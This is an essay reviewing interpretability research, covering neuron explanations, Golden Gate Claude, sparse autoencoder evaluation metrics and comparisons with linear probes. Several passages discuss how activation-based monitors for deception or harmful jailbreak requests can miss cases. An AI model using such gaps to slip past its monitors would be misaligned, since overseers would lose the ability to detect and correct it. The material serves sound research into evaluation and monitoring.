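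Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 23 in 40. The most atypical 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

Bolukbasi and colleagues still found some evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly each activated a neuron, and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. For about 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four datasets. Chance would produce about that rate in a single dataset, but almost never in all four. This evidence uses the whole range of activations, while the top-ten list shows only the highest.

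### Why the top says little about the rest

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences and a neuron activates on 40 of them. The ten that activate it most strongly are all about songs, so the researcher labels the neuron "songs". Of the other 30, six are about songs and 24 are about dates, pockets and other things. Another 64 sentences about songs don't activate the neuron.

*Recall* is the share of activating sentences that fit the explanation, which is 16 out of 40, or 0.4. *Precision* is the share of song sentences that activate the neuron, which is 16 out of 80, or 0.2. Among the top ten activating sentences, recall is 10 out of 10. Precision also looks perfect, but only because a list of activating sentences can't include the 64 song sentences that don't activate the neuron.

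*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most existing evaluations of neuron explanations for checking only whether an explanation fits the inputs that activate the neuron most, which measures recall and ignores precision. Vague explanations therefore score well. In one example, the explanation "English sentences" would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.04.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) tested how much a neuron's weaker activations matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each of the strongest images has several times the effect of an average one, but there are so few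 of them that most of the neuron's effect comes from weaker activations. One earlier method wrote its descriptions from the 15 strongest images, which accounted for about 0.25% of the effect.

### Grading explanations written by GPT-4

Large models have too many neurons for people to inspect by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each word. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

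*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a better score that the team also devised. It replaces the real values in the network with GPT-4's predictions and measures how much the network's output changes. This takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The title overstated the results. According to OpenAI's announcement, the team published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or higher, but most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations only describe a correlation, so they might fail badly on unfamiliar text. The paper's contributions list credits one researcher with being the first to notice that the explanations were too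 broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a sample of 300 of the best explanations, all of which had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fit it, and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the explanation. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that should have activated a neuron didn't. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the words that did activate a neuron. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and the neuron for four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

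OpenAI's score missed such errors because of how it chose its test text. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. The strongest ones all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about one in 2,000. EleutherAI, a research group, also describes this way of scoring as biased towards recall. For example, if a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" has high recall but low precision.

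Huang and colleagues' test is stricter than OpenAI's claim in one respect: it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI said only that a score of 0.8 means an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's *strongest* activations. Weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain may therefore account for some of the lost recall, but the low precision is harder to explain this way.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons do what the explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons carries the year, then copying their values from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. On most tasks, neurons picked by explanation score had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than neurons picked simply because their activations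 tracked the relevant words in the test inputs.

This finding may mean that the explanations are bad, or that single neurons are the wrong things to explain. Huang and colleagues lean towards the latter as part of the answer, because they found no task where changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour. They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. OpenAI had said that its method covered only the inputs a neuron responds to, not its effects, so the intervention test doesn't refute the paper, but it does show that the explanations are not a reliable way to decide which neurons to edit. The narrower claim that remains is that GPT-4 can suggest roughly what a small minority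 of neurons respond to.

The problem continued when researchers moved from neurons to latents, the units of sparse autoencoders. They may have 16,384 to 262,144 latents to describe. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new text to fit each latent's explanation and checked whether the latent activated. Eight latents in its sample had explanation scores above 0.9 but activated on none of the new text. For three of them, the cause may have been a quirk in how the generated passages began. Other latents had low scores even though their meaning looked clear to a reader. *DECODE* (2026) still describes automated explainers as prone to unfaithful explanations.

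### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public chat with an altered version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and found a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed this latent at a value far above its normal range. The altered model steered unrelated conversations towards the bridge and sometimes described itself as the bridge.

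This was stronger evidence than a list of top-activating sentences, because the researchers had intervened on the model and its behaviour changed as expected from the latent's label. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that controlled the model's behaviour this way. The demonstration was good evidence that this direction in Claude's activations has something to do with the bridge.

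The bridge demonstration couldn't show much about how the latent works in normal use, because the model never drives it to such extreme values by itself. It also couldn't show that the latent is active whenever the bridge comes up, or that other latents are as clear as this one, which the researchers chose because it was vivid. The demonstration left open whether editing latents is useful, since an instruction in the prompt to keep talking about the bridge would probably produce similar conversations. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, criticized the paper behind the demonstration for not comparing its edits with other methods.

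A commenter on Casper's post proposed a more informative experiment: fix the latents for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, and see whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changed. The same commenter looked at a latent that Anthropic had labeled as the idea of an advanced AI system becoming uncontrollable. If the latent's activation strength measured how relevant a text was, weak activations should have occurred on texts that barely touched on the idea. But one of the weakest was on a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. The commenter admitted to picking this line by hand, but that matters less than it would for a favourable example, because a single clear exception can count against a general claim. A monitor that raised an alarm only at high activations would have missed the line.

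Other commenters defended the work. One thought it was important to know whether the method still works on large models, pointed out that independent researchers can't run that experiment, and added that some eye-catching results help build excitement for the field. Another argued that hype attracts sharp criticism, which exposes flaws. This is partly true of the earlier cases too. Bolukbasi and colleagues first looked for meaningful neurons in a single dataset, and discovered the illusion when they tried to confirm their findings in another. Huang and colleagues could test OpenAI's explanations because OpenAI had published all of them, including the poor ones.

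But another commenter thought people should not overrate a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures, and would have preferred less excitement about this style of research. The benefit of an example depends on whether somebody then tests the idea behind it, and a new method's supporters may feel little need to once the example has convinced them. The OpenAI team built a small version of this kind of testing into its method. It asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to an explanation, ran them through the network, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the results, which raised the scores.

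## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

Many interpretability researchers suspected, as Huang and colleagues did, that single neurons are the wrong things to explain. A neuron in a language model is often *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so no short description fits it.

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network has to represent far more features than an activation has numbers, so it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. Overlapping features rarely interfere with each other as long as only a few are present at a time. One neuron contributes to many directions and therefore responds to many things. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions rather than study individual neurons, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions without labels.

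### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations. It has to rebuild each activation x through a wide middle layer of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. An *encoder* works out how active each latent is, and a *decoder* turns the latents back into an activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds one number per latent, and the function f sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

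‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the *sparsity penalty*, which increases with total latent activation and is weighted by λ.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has latents A, B and C with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as either 3 × A + 4 × B or 5 × C. The sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours C. Researchers hope that C is then a feature the network itself uses.

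Some designs drop the penalty and use a *top-k rule*, which keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this rule across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent is set to zero, and Matryoshka autoencoders arrange their latents hierarchically. In a typical case, the activation has 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder has 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 are active at a time.

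### The hopes and the first results

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the method caught on. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and a separate team used it on small language models and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, the work behind Golden Gate Claude, and Gao and colleagues did the same with GPT-4. The method had turned muddled neurons into readable units in a toy model, and now it seemed to work on models that millions of people used.

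Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would not only produce readable units but also let them "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", then use that list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), who quote this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that it assumes there is one correct way to split a network into features and that autoencoders can find it.

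### Three scores and what they leave out

Since the true features are unknown, researchers judged autoencoders mainly by three proxy metrics.

*Explained variance* measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect copy scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The score doesn't show which directions the autoencoder used, because many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

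*Sparsity* is usually measured as the average number of active latents, written L0. A lower L0 is better if the reconstruction stays good. But a sparse description of an activation need not match how the network represents it. In the example above, C scores better on sparsity whether or not the network represents it as a single feature.

*Judged interpretability* applies the idea behind OpenAI's neuron explanations to latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. Another copy of the model, given only the description, then guesses whether each of 100 new passages activates the latent. Half of them do, and the score is the fraction of guesses that are correct. A latent that detects only the word "the" could score perfectly, since the test doesn't measure how much computation lies behind a concept or whether the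 network uses it.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features, but they can test autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose. In their first experiment, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. They built each activation by adding up about 20 of these directions in varying amounts. They gave each of four current autoencoder designs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, numbers that researchers don't know for a real model. For each true feature, they then found the closest latent direction.

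When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The plain TopK design found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three had learned a different set of directions that reconstructed the data fairly well.

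Real features probably vary enormously in how often they occur, so the researchers also ran a version in which some were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. By the formula the researchers used, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. This is a problem for safety work, which often concerns rare behaviour.

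The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, and TopK again did better than the other three on a separate benchmark with correlated features. They also warn that this advantage doesn't carry over to real language models.

With a real model, researchers can at least check whether an autoencoder learns the same latents when it is trained twice. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

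For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. For a smaller one on Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in no other run. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of the US Supreme Court and had an explanation score of 0.87, while its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to stray characters inside words.

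Agreement across seeds depends on the design. Older autoencoders with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had reported more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, with fewer latents. Longer training also helped, but larger autoencoders agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way of dividing up activation space but not a full list of what the model uses. That seems right, and it means the plan of checking a model against a complete list fails, because any single run misses latents that another run would have found. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

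Starting autoencoders from the same seed can also make them appear to agree when they otherwise wouldn't. Another team had encouraging results matching latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on that.

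### Sparsity can hide a feature

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an error that the sparsity penalty causes. The word "short" has the features "is the word short" and "starts with S", so an autoencoder with a latent for each should activate both. If the latents' directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. But the autoencoder can tilt the "short" latent's direction to point halfway between the two. That latent can then reconstruct the activation equally well alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training rewards the autoencoder for leaving the "starts with S" latent off for this word.

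Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They first showed it on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature appeared only with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

They then looked for the same thing in an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent looked like a reliable detector of words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. To see which latent the model relied on, they asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. That effect mostly disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's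 direction, so that part had been carrying the information about the first letter.

Absorption turned up in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the size or the sparsity didn't get rid of it. It differs from harmless splitting, where a larger autoencoder divides "starts with L" into one latent for capitals and one for small letters, and anyone can find both and combine them. When a feature is absorbed, its latent fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature, and nobody would notice this from the examples that do activate it. Someone who used a "deception" latent as an alarm could therefore miss particular kinds of deception, and a better sparsity score wouldn't show this.

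### Readable latents from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 saliency-map test, which replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, to autoencoders trained on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models, on versions with randomised weights, and on a control in which every word got fresh random noise in place of its usual input each time it appeared. A large language model then explained 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the explanations identified the words that activated the latents.

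On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. On the smallest models, randomised networks scored clearly lower. Bricken and colleagues had already run this check in 2023 on a one-layer model, and the scores for the trained and random versions differed. The scores failed the check only when others repeated it on much larger models.

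Heap and colleagues suggest why random networks do so well. Text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one sentence. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero features and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find the sparse features of the input. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that random networks may even make the activations sparser.

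This is also the main defence of autoencoders. Defenders say that an autoencoder trained on a random network correctly shows that the network does little more than pass its input along. A commenter in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays the view of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers that the results are valid but partly explained by the automatic explanation pipeline. The commenter adds that it is no surprise if autoencoders learn features of the data and not of the model. The defence is a reasonable reply to the claim that autoencoders find nothing, but it is a large concession, since people wanted the method to show what the model computes.

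Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different words. A latent that responds to one word scores zero, and one that responds to many words in similar contexts scores higher. In trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer. In randomised models it generally stayed low, so their latents tended to detect only one or a few words. The interpretability score had not captured this difference. The researchers first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed it, which shifted the criticism from the autoencoders to the scores.

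The defence also explains why the result varies with the subject. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones. A knight fork doesn't appear in the input as a rare symbol, the way an unusual word does, so a random network can't simply pass it along.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They had noticed that after 5% of the training, reconstruction was already close to its final level, while most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. So they built three versions of the autoencoder, each with one part kept at or near its random starting values. In the first, the decoder directions are fixed. In the second, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least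 0.8 with their starting points. In the third, the encoder weights are fixed, so what activates each latent is random.

Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they used two tests that should be harder to pass by luck. *Sparse probing* finds the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent, where guessing gives 0.5. *Causal editing* replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages the results for the country and the language.

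In the paper's summary, the handicapped versions score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table below gives the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
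| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The baseline with the fixed decoder scored 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, while the one whose decoder could move scored 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of latents reached an interpretability score above 0.7. Across all the models and layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better in every comparison of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, although the gaps in probing and editing are often small.

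The movable decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to bring a random direction to a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent limited this way has practically no chance of reaching the exact direction of a given feature, but it can still turn a long way towards it, and its encoder is free to learn. Their tighter test is better evidence. It set the limit at 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, and the scores were still 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for probing.

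An edit that changes nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails the Japan part and passes the French part. On the other two model layers in the study, trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and nearly all the handicapped ones scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One baseline on Llama 3 8B had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing, and still got 0.485. The similar scores on these layers are therefore weak evidence about random directions, but they support the paper's main claim that passing these tests isn't evidence of meaningful features.

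Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the three handicapped versions alongside it and report the gap on each score. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal since the paper came out in February 2026. Some researchers have started to use this kind of control. For example, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of autoencoders for images, compares five ordinary autoencoders with five that have random decoders.

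### Whether the scores can rank autoencoders

An interpretability score might still help people choose between two autoencoders, even if it can't certify either one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each autoencoder an interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, they amplified latents and had a language model judge whether each latent's concept appeared in the output while the text stayed fluent and followed the user's instruction.

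The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for very sparse autoencoders and disappeared for the least sparse ones. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions. This made steering work much better, but the correlation among these latents fell to about zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defends autoencoders in a separate dispute about how they compare with other steering methods.

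In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who led the work on absorption and helped develop SAEBench, audits six of SAEBench's tests. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the score varied. Some scores hardly changed. For probing with one latent, though, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained autoencoder and the one with the fixed decoder scored 0.03 apart on this test, so someone who had trained and tested one of each couldn't have reliably told them apart.

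Two of the tests did much worse. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a classifier on biased examples, such as ones where every doctor is a man, then ablates the latents linked to the unwanted concept to see how much of the bias goes away. *Targeted probe perturbation* ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether other classifiers stay accurate. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained. Chanin also built artificial data with known features and a perfect autoencoder for it. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

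The remaining tests could separate very different designs but often failed to separate similar ones, which researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements, including four of reconstruction, could distinguish differences between the variants from noise. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

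The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5, and Chanin suggests that other tests could improve in the same way. On the artificial data, probing scores generally rose as autoencoders came closer to the true features, which no one had shown for most of these measures. But the scores hit a ceiling. When the probe could use 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between an autoencoder's directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

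## Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools on practical tasks

The tests in Chanin's audit compare one autoencoder with another. Someone who has to keep harmful requests out of a live service would also compare autoencoders with other methods, and the outcome depends heavily on how good those methods are. Suppose an autoencoder helps to catch 95 out of 100 harmful requests, a keyword search catches 60, and an ordinary linear probe on the same activations also catches 95. A comparison with only the keyword search would credit the autoencoder with the other 35, even though any competent tool could have found the information needed to catch them. The autoencoder would look good because the baseline was weak and the task was easier than anyone had noticed.

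By early 2025, few researchers had compared sparse autoencoders with strong alternatives on a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists three studies in which autoencoders had helped, each about a single example, and only two in which they hadn't.

### Probing with scarce, skewed or faulty data

Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help on a task that is hard to fake, and they chose probing. A probe on the whole activation should do well with plenty of clean data because it can use every number in the activation, but it may learn accidental patterns when data is scarce or faulty. They expected autoencoders to help in those cases, because a probe that sees only a few meaningful latents has fewer accidental patterns to learn.

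The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the activation at the end of each text, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, through a public autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a simple classifier to them. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

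Anyone who tries enough probes on 113 datasets will find some where an autoencoder wins by luck. The team therefore chose a method for each dataset by its validation score, as a practitioner might, and only then looked at the test score. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly. Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, or when they varied the share of "yes" examples between 5% and 95%. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels would be wrong too, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the simplest baseline, and again the autoencoder didn't help.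 On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, logistic regression often did better than the autoencoder probe.

One of these failures occurred because a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms was detecting the English phrase rather than the concept. It scored 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. They then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and it wasn't active at all on the French one.

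The team also wanted to know why researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024. Those researchers had used the whole text instead of only its last word. For each latent, they took the highest activation anywhere in the text, which makes sense because a latent is zero in most places. They did the same for each number in the baseline's activations, but each of those numbers mixes many features, so its highest value means little.

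Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that could search a text properly. It learns two directions, q and v, and computes a weighted sum over the activations x₁, x₂, … of the words in the text:

score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + …, where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / (exp(x₁ · q) + exp(x₂ · q) + …)

In the new probe, the direction q determines how much each word counts, and v determines what the probe detects in them. On 60 of the datasets, autoencoder probes that used the whole text beat baselines that used only the last word 19.6% of the time. Adding the new probe to the baselines reduced this to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had come from limiting the baselines to the last word.

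Kantamneni and colleagues point out that probing is a proxy, and that even a list of a model's true features might help a probe only a little, so they don't present this result as a judgment of autoencoders in general.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to safety work, in which they tried to detect users' harmful intent, including in kinds of prompt that were absent from the detector's training data. They expected autoencoders to do well because they thought harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. A probe on a few latents would then find these concepts, while a probe on the whole activation might also learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts.

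The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with *jailbreaks* added, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safeguards, for instance by telling it to play a character in a show. Others looked harmful but were innocent, for instance because they asked only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

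An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with more latents, up to 50, fitted it almost perfectly but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, and further training on chat data closed about half the gap.

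Part of the problem is that the autoencoder loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score dropped by 0.002 on familiar kinds of test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the chat training, the drop was still 0.039. An autoencoder that reconstructs ordinary text well may therefore still lose information that a detector needs when the prompts change.

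The comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe benefited from a correction to the data that an autoencoder had prompted. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final test.

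People also disagreed about what the result means. Sam Marks, whose own work on autoencoders comes up below, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. On his view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers rather than autoencoders, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own notion of harm, slightly different from the one in the datasets, and that predicting its behaviour would require understanding that notion. They proposed testing whether latents predict the model's own refusals instead of human labels.

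These are good objections to the claim that the test shows autoencoders failed to find the model's concepts. They do less to defend autoencoders as a practical tool, because someone who wants to stop harmful requests needs to detect what humans consider harmful. A member of the DeepMind team replied that he would have been happy if autoencoders had come close, but that the gap was large enough to imply they had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of them or because the autoencoders were poor.

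The team moved away from basic research on autoencoders after this, though it had other reasons too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Autoencoders had also done worse than baselines at unlearning. One study had found them better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues thought successes like this were mostly niche or contrived, since an autoencoder probably finds such a simple concept easily. The DeepMind and Kantamneni results aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

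### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and making a model write about it. The 500 concepts came from public labels of autoencoder latents, which gave autoencoders some advantage because each concept already had a latent believed to represent it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and the researchers gathered 144 examples with and without the concept for the methods that need labeled examples.

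One of the simplest methods, *difference of means*, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Researchers can use the resulting direction as a probe or add it to the activations to steer the model.

For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. A model that talked fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question would therefore score zero. The table gives averages over two Gemma models and two layers in each.

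| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
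| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting steered better than the autoencoder on 94.5% of the concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Difference of means beat the autoencoder on 58.7%, a small advantage, and both methods steered badly. The linear probe was one of the best methods at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering, so a direction that tracks a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

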